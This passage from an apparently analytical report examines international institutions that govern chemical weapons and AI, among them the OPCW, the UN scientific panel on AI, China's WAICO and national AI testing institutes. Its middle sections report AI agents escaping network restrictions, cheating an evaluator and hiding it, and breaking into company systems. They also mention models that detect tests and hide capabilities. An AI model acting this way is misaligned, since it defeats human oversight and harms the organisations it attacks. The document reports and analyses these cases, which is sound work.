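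Eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, then called a special session of the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. Ahmet Üzümcü, the Director-General, had called the lack of anyone to assign blame a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that on 27 June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself assign blame. Another 46 countries attended but did not vote either way. Opponents had proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes.

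The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* requires its staff to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. For attacks elsewhere, the Director-General may help identify those responsible if the country concerned asks. The OPCW cannot put anyone on trial, but it must pass information to the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria.

Russia said that naming culprits "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", according to AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018). Countries that were not allies of Syria also voted against the UK's draft decision, including South Africa, the Philippines and India. In the *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018), published by the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, India praised the Convention as one of the most successful disarmament agreements. In November,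 an attempt to curb the new power failed by 82 votes to 30, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

Spies had also targeted the OPCW that spring. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague. Their car, parked at a hotel beside the OPCW, contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then working on the Douma attack and on the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The Netherlands expelled the officers and made the case public in October. Russia called their trip routine. Secrecy agreements and rules for inspectors don't stop outsiders from breaking into a network, so a body that holds other countries' secrets also needs good computer security.

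On 21 April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office (Agence Europe, *EU welcomes suspension of Damascus' voting rights in OPCW*). They had never done this to a member before (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria and Russia replied that the West had politicised the organisation.

Russia lost its place on the Executive Council in November 2023 and has failed to win it back in each of the three years since. In the vote of 24 November 2026, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*. According to Telyashev (2026), *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military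 and political interests now held more than a third of the seats and would lead the Council. He exaggerates their power, because substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a group of this size can block a decision but cannot take one alone.

The Council restored Syria's rights, including its vote, on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, according to Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Some of Assad's weapons were still awaiting destruction. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete a list of measures first. In November 2025, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), members instead let the Council decide on the basis of "any progress made" and added that this set no precedent.

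### Neutrality after naming culprits

Opponents of the 2018 decision feared that an inspectorate that names culprits would stop being neutral. If neutrality means judging everyone by the same standard, the record is fairly good, since investigators blamed both the Syrian government and Islamic State, which was fighting it. In 2026 a Syrian official told Reuters that the new government had found munitions similar to those used in past gas attacks, which supports findings that Assad and Russia had denied for years.

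The Douma case is the main exception critics cite. In 2019 someone leaked an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, who doubted that aircraft had dropped the gas cylinders found there. The organisation replied that he had not seen all the evidence, and investigated the leak as a breach of confidentiality. In 2023 its identification team concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The rules that protect a member's secrets can also hide disagreements among staff, which makes a disputed finding harder for outsiders to judge.

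Neutrality can also mean that all sides accept the body as fair, and naming culprits has weakened that acceptance. The joint team lost its mandate after it blamed Syria. According to The Moscow Times, Russia and its allies challenged the OPCW's 2019 budget in November 2018, although members usually pass budgets by consensus. A review of the treaty that month also ended without an agreed text, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*.

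But some of the worst pressure came earlier or had other causes. Members removed Bustani 16 years before the OPCW could name users of chemical weapons, and the Russian officers were in The Hague two months before the vote that gave it that power. When Russia lost its Council seat in 2023, no OPCW investigation had named it as a user, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a likelier reason for the loss. UNSCOM lost Iraq's trust by letting governments use its inspections for their own purposes.

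Syria's return suggests that a country can work with the organisation that blamed its army. But its new leaders had fought that army, so they had no reason to dispute the findings. Assad stayed in power for more than four years after the OPCW's own team first blamed his air force. Cooperation did not improve in that time, though he had been obstructing inspectors since long before the team's finding.

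## The UN scientific panel on AI and its limit to non-military matters

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI summarise other people's published research, and no government has to act on what they write. The Panel does not inspect sites or accuse anyone, whereas OPCW staff enter military sites and, since 2018, have also had the power to name those who used chemical weapons. Despite the Panel's more limited role, states excluded military AI from its work entirely, which makes its commitment a scope exclusion.

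### How the limit grew

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to govern AI. The Panel presents its annual report there. The Dialogue makes no rules, but its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

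Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the non-military limit became wider with each draft. In revision 2 of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, the words "non-military domain" describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first decided to create the Panel. They do not directly limit the Panel. Revision 3 applies the limit to the resolution, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Under that wording, the Panel's members might still have argued that they could take up military AI on their own initiative.

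Revision 4 closed that opening. This UN General Assembly text confines everything the Panel and the Dialogue do to "the non-military domain" and excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes". The final resolution kept the wording. Negotiators were changing the rules on membership in the same drafts:

| Text | What the non-military limit covers | Disclosure of interests | Cap on members | Nominations by states |
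|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | The Global Digital Compact | Encouraged | None | Due consideration |
| Revision 3 | The resolution | Required | Two per nationality | Due consideration |
| Revision 4 | The resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | Required | Two per affiliation | Not mentioned |
| Final text | Same as revision 4 | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation | Due consideration |

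The UN General Assembly put the limit to non-military matters in the resolution's preamble rather than in the numbered paragraphs that contain the Panel's instructions. In paragraph 1, the Assembly asks the Panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and makes no exception for armed forces. The Panel's members have treated the limit as binding, though they could have treated it as background, since a preamble normally explains a resolution without adding duties to it.

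"Artificial intelligence for military purposes" could mean either systems built for armed forces or any system they use, including general-purpose models that civilians also use. The clause mentions only the military, so the Panel can still examine AI used by police forces, border guards and civilian intelligence services.

### Forty experts from 37 countries

Anyone outside the UN's own staff could apply for a seat on the panel. The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

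The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The nationality cap mainly limits the two countries that dominate AI. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Each has two of the panel's 40 members, as does Germany. The other 34 members all come from different countries, so Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one seat each, as do France and Japan.

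The panel includes members from countries that are enemies. An Iranian, an Israeli and two Americans all put their names to the July report in a year when Iran was at war with Israel and the United States. India and Pakistan each have a member too. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Agreement was probably easier because nobody had to negotiate on behalf of a government, and perhaps also because the report has no chapter on weapons.

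Negotiators worried more about companies than about rival governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, recalls that governments widely agreed on protecting the Panel from large technology firms. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for such firms in the United States, some of which are accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The cap of two members per affiliation allows this because the four do not all work for the same firm.

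Industry has more influence on the Panel than its share of seats suggests, because the Panel may only summarise existing research, and companies pay for much of it. Oweke argues that this funding favours commercial applications over the study of effects on society. Still, the four members from industry cannot outvote the other 36, and company staff know things about the newest models that outsiders do not.

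The main safeguard is that candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it sets no consequence for a conflict of interest. It also does not bar members who do military research or whose employers sell to armed forces, because the non-military limit applies only to the subjects the Panel covers.

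### Who decides where the line runs

Governments wrote the non-military limit but have little power to enforce it. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a way for governments to give the Panel administrative and procedural guidance. According to Oweke, global North countries opposed any channel for government influence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the developing countries' bloc stressed sovereignty and full inclusion, while the European Union stressed scientific independence.

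Developing countries had a precedent in the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. If the AI panel worked that way, a government could demand the removal of a passage on military AI before publication.

The Panel's findings need no review or approval by the UN, and governments can respond only afterwards, in sessions that the General Assembly holds with the co-chairs up to twice a year. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opened one of these sessions, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel's members therefore decide for themselves what counts as military, and a government that thinks they have strayed into military matters can do little until the Assembly reviews the mandate.

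This independence also lets the Panel work quickly. The climate body takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports and the biodiversity body about three, whereas the Panel published its first report less than five months after its appointment. But the same independence means that its work receives less outside scrutiny, especially the short thematic briefs it can issue between annual reports.

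The resolution does not set out how the Panel should make decisions or handle disagreement. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. When the Panel's members were appointed, Britain asked them to agree on their own procedures and publish them. In October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson still listed "structural opacity" among their complaints about the Panel (*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

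Governments also tried to limit the UN bureaucracy's role in the panel, because UN agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The UN says the secretariat supports the panel's scientific work but does not direct it.

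### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States had requested the recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

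The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

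The charge of regulation is weak, because the Panel cannot make rules or even recommend policies. The appeal to core missions is odd, because the Panel may not address the military side of peace and security, and the United States had let the resolution with that limit pass by consensus six months earlier. Taken literally, the American argument would support a UN panel on military AI, but the representative did not propose one. Human rights, another core mission, is one of the seven areas that the July report covers.

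Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that, according to available information, the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against one name. It abstained, and on the same day joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel.

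Ukraine's complaint concerned a bank and a government at war with Ukraine, and it did not allege that the expert had done military work. Even if he had, the resolution would not have excluded him. In the UN's summaries of the August and February debates, no speaker objected to the non-military limit.

### What the July report covers

In a short passage near the end of the July report, the Panel cites the resolution and excludes military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. It also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain.

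The report nevertheless covers cyberattacks at length. The Panel describes how AI models found flaws that decades of human review had missed, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models. On a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. The Panel warns that attackers could use the same abilities against critical infrastructure.

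The attackers in these passages are "criminals and bad actors" or "private actors". Military hacking units could use the same models to find the same flaws, but the Panel does not discuss such units. Defence ministries can still learn from the report what the models can do.

The Panel treats biological weapons similarly, listing misuse by "non-State actors" among the subjects on which science cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use a dangerous agent, but researchers do not have a good understanding of how large the risk is. The Panel's mandate would not cover a government laboratory that used the same AI model to build the same weapon.

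The Panel's mandate covers surveillance, including by states. The Panel writes that AI enables monitoring of whole populations and greater control of society "by governments and businesses", which it treats as a threat to privacy. It makes no exception for intelligence agencies. But the passages on surveillance run to only a few sentences and name no country, agency or case. The report gives a full page to faked recordings in elections, including robocalls that imitated a head of state, and the resolution would have allowed similar coverage of surveillance.

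In practice, the Panel separates military from non-military matters by who uses a technology, not by the technology itself. This test clearly classifies a criminal gang as non-military and an infantry brigade as military. It is less clear for hackers paid by a military intelligence service, or for a company that sells the same surveillance system to both the police and the army. The Panel offers no rule for such cases.

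Defining non-military AI by who uses it also hides some effects of civilian technology. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that openly releasing highly capable models could affect how countries compete over military AI. The Panel gives a page to open models, which developers cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them. It considers their value to farmers and clinics in poorer countries and their possible use for malware, but not what they offer an army that could not build such a model itself.

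### AI agents that broke into another company

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came even closer to military matters. It examines an incident at the US company OpenAI between May and July 2026. OpenAI was training and testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

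Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period studied. No human directed the individual steps. If a military unit had directed the agents against a foreign company, the break-in would presumably have been outside the Panel's mandate.

The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not show that humans can control more capable agents. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel adds that keeping AI safe may now concern "collective security" and not just the way companies are run. The UN Security Council traditionally handles collective security.

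Tucker and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They say the Panel presented a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and paid too little attention to legal liability. The complaint is partly fair, because the title and most of the argument concern the agents' behaviour. But the Panel also found that basic security practices had been overlooked, stated that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices", and discussed liability and the difficulty of proving who caused what.

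The dispute matters for the non-military limit because the two explanations call for different institutions. If the problem is corporate negligence, courts and national regulators can deal with it. If agents might escape human control and cross borders, governments will want to discuss them as a security threat, and diplomats will find it harder to keep civilian and military AI in separate meetings.

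That discussion began on 23 September 2026, two days after the brief appeared, when the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. "This Council faces an unprecedented threat," Bengio told its members, according to the text on his website, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He described AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks in violation of their instructions.

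Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on making AI safe by design. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who also spoke, both supported international cooperation on standards or testing.

Bengio did not break the non-military limit by going there. The limit applies to what the Panel studies and does not restrict whom its members address, and he was describing systems that companies had built for civilian use. He came closer to breaking the rule against prescribing policy, because he was asking for specific agreements. Members serve in a personal capacity and may hold their own opinions, but Xinhua introduced him as co-chair of the Panel.

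The governments at the meeting disagreed about what should follow. France, which chaired it, wanted common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's representative accepted that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide how and any international talks to be between governments and proceed by consensus. Such talks would give every state a veto and leave little room for independent scientists.

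### The UN's separate work on military AI

A panel limited to non-military matters cannot study AI designed to kill or whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned in October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", as quoted in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

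Excluding military AI disadvantages some countries more than others. Large military powers employ their own specialists and can test the systems they buy. The Panel found that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, even for civilian purposes. These countries would gain most from an independent account of military AI, which the Panel is not allowed to write.

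Defenders of the limit can reply that the UN handles military AI elsewhere. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In a further resolution a year later, it called for the informal exchanges of June 2026 in Geneva. The talks on autonomous weapons began before either resolution. The separation also shows in the resolution that created the Panel, which recalls six earlier Assembly resolutions but not the one on military AI.

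UNIDIR, the newest part of this military track, set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in summer 2026. ABC News describes the center as the UN's first permanent platform on the subject. All five recognised nuclear powers have given it money. In October UNIDIR announced a forum on military uses of AI and a separate project on how armed groups misuse it. UNIDIR is also consulting defence companies, software developers and investors about voluntary guidelines for industry.

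It is remarkable that these five governments fund the same institute while Russia is at war in Ukraine and the other four are divided over Iran. The American contribution also makes the US vote against the Panel easier to understand, because opposing the civilian body and helping to pay for the military one fits the US argument about core missions. However, the donor governments may also have the most to hide. The institute has a reason to be cautious when it studies its own donors' armed forces, and ABC News does not report the size of the contributions or any conditions attached to them.

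This work answers the objection only in part. The June 2026 exchanges and the talks on autonomous weapons are meetings of diplomats, who present their governments' positions and do not produce a regular, independent assessment of the evidence. UNIDIR does research and could come closer to producing one, but Geiss was vague about what the new forum would do. The forum's participants are not chosen through an open call with a nationality cap and a vote in the Assembly, as the panel's members are, so small states have no comparable assurance that people from countries like theirs helped write the findings.

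### Where the two tracks meet

The civilian and military tracks have no formal connection. The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, which is also limited to non-military matters, and no UN body is responsible for working out what the findings mean for armed forces. Someone should do this work, because the July report describes models that can detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. A general-purpose model keeps that tendency when an army installs it, which matters to officers who rely on test results.

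Informal contact between the Panel and the military talks is easier. The Panel may consult outside experts, and the resolution does not prevent it from talking to UNIDIR. Diplomats in the military talks can read the Panel's reports. The two tracks also share at least one subject: UNIDIR is studying armed groups that use AI, and the Panel covers malicious use by non-state actors, so both could examine the same group and the same model without exceeding their mandates.

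The tracks therefore share some subjects, and Bengio's address to the Security Council brought them into direct contact. They do not overlap on the use of AI by states' own armed forces, where the gap is largest. UNIDIR could help close this gap by publishing a companion to each of the Panel's annual reports, setting out which findings apply to military systems. The Panel could then keep its limit to non-military matters. But governments might start to treat the Panel as part of the military debate and scrutinise its membership accordingly.

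The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's mandate at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Revision 2 stated that the Assembly "shall" review the Panel and the Dialogue then, but the final text says only that it "may" decide whether their terms of reference continue. A decision to end or change the mandate at that session would come well before the members' terms expire in February 2029. Since the limit is part of an ordinary resolution, the Assembly could widen or remove it by a vote.

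Preparations begin at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review. Revision 4 had called for a negotiated declaration at this stage. The consultations take place under resolution 79/325, so the non-military limit presumably applies to them too. Governments that want to discuss changing the limit may have to do so elsewhere.

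## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

An article of the founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) limits it to civilian AI, whereas the UN Panel's limit is in the preamble of a resolution. WAICO's tasks are also more practical than the Panel's, and some of its work could be useful to an army. The Panel summarises research, while WAICO is meant to build skills, bring buyers and suppliers of AI together, and encourage members to develop open-source software.

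China's government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

### What the agreement sets up

The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras describes the main articles in a commentary on an international law blog. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI between countries, and deal with AI's risks together.

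Under Article 3, WAICO will match supply and demand among its members, help them build their AI skills, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It will also support joint research and open-source software, and promote convergence with the UN's work on governing AI.

The member states meet in a Council, which makes decisions, elects a chairperson and can create subsidiary bodies. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

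Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the country classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals may also give money, provided the Council approves and the gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes. An arms manufacturer could presumably pay for a civilian project on these terms. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects.

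Any state can apply to join, and the Council approves applications, though Magliveras notes that the agreement sets no criteria. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but still owes any unpaid contributions. Magliveras describes no procedure for expelling a member.

### What the civilian limit covers

Article 3 confines WAICO to the civilian domain of AI, a scope exclusion that bars the Council from drawing up rules for military AI. Because WAICO will run projects, the clause should also bar it from military work, such as training an army's drone operators or finding a defence ministry a supplier of targeting software.

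The limit applies to the organisation, not to its members' own military programmes. Magliveras does not describe any peaceful-use pledge either. A government could apparently use a model obtained through WAICO, or an engineer trained there, for military work without breaching the agreement. By contrast, CERN's agreements with non-member countries forbid military use of its results, and the IAEA requires a similar promise before it helps to build a reactor.

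The day after the signing, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called for more than Article 3 requires of any member. He said that AI should develop in line with peace and sustainable development, not confrontation or military competition, according to the state newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda.

In the articles he covers, Magliveras mentions no inspectors to check the civilian-use limit and no body that rules on whether a project is civilian. The Council could create such a body under its power to set up subsidiary bodies. It could also ask recipients to promise civilian use, as CERN can in its contracts, though this would do little to control open-source software.

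### Military-civil fusion and its American counterparts

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he began leading a new Communist Party commission to direct it. China's 2017 national AI plan extended the policy to AI and called for regular coordination among universities, research institutes, companies and the defence industry.

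China's military-civil fusion policy makes a civilian limit hard to apply because it is meant to break down the separation between civilian and military research. Beihang University in Beijing, for example, does both civilian and weapons research. If WAICO followed CERN's practice, it could work with a civilian group there only if the group was clearly separate from colleagues doing military research. The policy does not turn every Chinese AI company into a military contractor, however, and officials have had trouble putting parts of it into practice.

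The United States has comparable links. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which the Department of Defense funds. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose general-purpose models civilians also use. American law also lets the government require companies to put defence orders first.

American companies, however, are freer to refuse in public. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage, and Anthropic has openly disputed the terms on which the Department of Defense may use its model. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk by opposing its government this way.

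Because of these links, WAICO would rule out many of the strongest AI laboratories in either country if it judged partners by everything they do. It could instead judge each project by its stated purpose, but a crop-monitoring project with Beihang would then qualify even if the university's military researchers could later use the same methods to analyse satellite pictures of troops. WAICO will probably judge by project, since its host would otherwise struggle to supply partners. Article 3 would then keep out openly military projects but do little to stop skills and software from reaching armed forces.

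### Votes and the first three members

Under Article 7, the Council can meet when two-thirds of all members attend. It decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

With the original 29 signatories as members, the smallest valid majority works out as follows:

29 × 2/3 = 19.3, so at least 20 members must attend

20 × 2/3 = 13.3, so at least 14 must vote in favour

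Magliveras gives 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and he calculates that one vote would be enough in a Council of three. By the same method, two votes would be needed, because one out of two is only half.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at quorum | Votes needed if all attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
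| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers. The UN General Assembly counts members as "voting" only if they vote for or against. If WAICO adopts that rule, 6 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of 20 where 11 members abstain. Under the same rule, a single vote could be enough in a Council of three if only two members came and one abstained.

The early ratifications matter more than the number needed for a full Council. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Xinhua. On 18 November the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance presumably counts as ratification, so in early December WAICO appeared to be one short of the three ratifications it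 needed.

If a third country ratifies and the others are slow to follow, China and Russia could meet without it, or outvote it if it attended. They could then adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and set the scale of contributions, before most signatories had a vote. A larger Council could change these decisions later, but only by consensus or a two-thirds majority. Magliveras warns that with so few members, WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement. Other signatories can prevent this by ratifying soon.

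China will have little formal power once most prospective members have joined. It will have one vote among 38, and Magliveras mentions no veto. If every member votes, any 13 can block a decision.

WAICO has done little so far beyond gathering signatures. On 9 November, according to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. The civilian limit is untested because there is no Council to apply Article 3 until the agreement enters into force.

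### Who has joined

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37. In November China counted 38 founding members but did not name the newest one.

SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 as Asian, including Russia, and the rest are 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The list includes large developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

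SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half the world's land and people. China itself supplies a large part of both.

The membership is also weak evidence of whether rivals can cooperate. Russia, Iran and Pakistan have joined, but their rivals Ukraine, Israel, the United States and India have not. Georgia and Russia are an exception. Both signed, although Georgia broke off diplomatic relations with Russia after their 2008 war. The UN Panel includes experts from more of the rival states, but they do not represent their governments.

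WAICO offers less to people outside government. According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. SESEC mentions no such status for campaign groups, universities or companies. Companies and individuals can give WAICO money, but they have no stated right to attend its meetings.

### A seat for developing countries, or Chinese standards

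China presents WAICO as an answer to unequal representation. A commentary in the Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. Few poorer countries were members of earlier AI initiatives, which suggests that the imbalance is real.

China also presents WAICO as supporting the UN. One of WAICO's stated priorities is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the Panel. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Guterres added that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and WAICO meets this principle on paper by letting any state apply.

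Sceptics see WAICO as an attempt to shift rule-making towards China. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as a counterweight to Western rules. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out alone. He cites a suggestion that China will use the organization to influence discussions at the UN, where 38 states would be about a fifth of the membership. Developing countries and the European Union already coordinate their positions there, so this would not be unusual.

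The critics' better argument comes from SESEC, which points out that most members have limited capabilities of their own and asks whether WAICO will end in "genuine pluralism" or in members adopting Chinese-led standards. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua. If WAICO matches a health ministry with a Chinese supplier, the ministry may adopt that supplier's data formats and testing methods as part of the purchase. Enough such purchases could make Chinese standards the norm without a vote in the Council.

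Members can also work with others, so that outcome is not inevitable. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026 (Казахстанская правда, *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership*, 2026). He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

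Once WAICO is running, outsiders can better judge the dispute by seeing who sells through its matching service and who writes the standards it recommends. If nearly all the sellers are Chinese, equal votes in the Council will matter little.

### Human rights

None of the purposes or functions that Magliveras lists mentions human rights, privacy or free expression. Article 2 refers to AI that is human-centred, ethical and trustworthy, but it gives individuals no right to complain about a particular system. The "non-discriminatory environment" in the same article concerns the development of AI. It probably refers to how countries are treated, for example through export controls on chips, and not to discrimination against individuals.

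The agreement refers to the UN Charter, whose purposes include promoting human rights. However, SESEC reports that WAICO also upholds national sovereignty, which governments often invoke against outside criticism of how they treat their citizens. Countries that want firmer guarantees can look to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights.

The civilian limit does not fill this gap, because police forces and most surveillance of citizens count as civilian. The Panel can examine and criticise such surveillance, but WAICO could help to supply it, for instance by matching an interior ministry with a company that sells facial recognition for city cameras. Article 3, as Magliveras describes it, would not prevent the sale.

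The Council could require an assessment of how a project would affect people's rights before backing it. Belarus, Iran and Myanmar, whose governments have jailed many of their critics, would be among the members voting on that requirement. The three could not block it by themselves, but governments that see such conditions as interference might join them. A lender or donor could also make the assessment a condition of its own funding, provided the Council accepted the money.

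## Government AI testing institutes and the turn to national security

WAICO's founding agreement confines it to civilian AI. Britain set no such limit on the institute it created in November 2023 to test advanced AI models, and the United States' own institute was soon working with the Department of Defense. Both institutes began as civilian bodies concerned with AI safety. They have since moved closer to defence and intelligence agencies, and both governments have removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

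### What the founding texts say

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute planned to test models for dual-use capabilities, such as how much they help someone commit cybercrime, work with dangerous chemicals or acquire weapons. It also planned to study effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy. Its testers would try to break models' safeguards and check whether models could escape human control by deceiving their operators or copying themselves.

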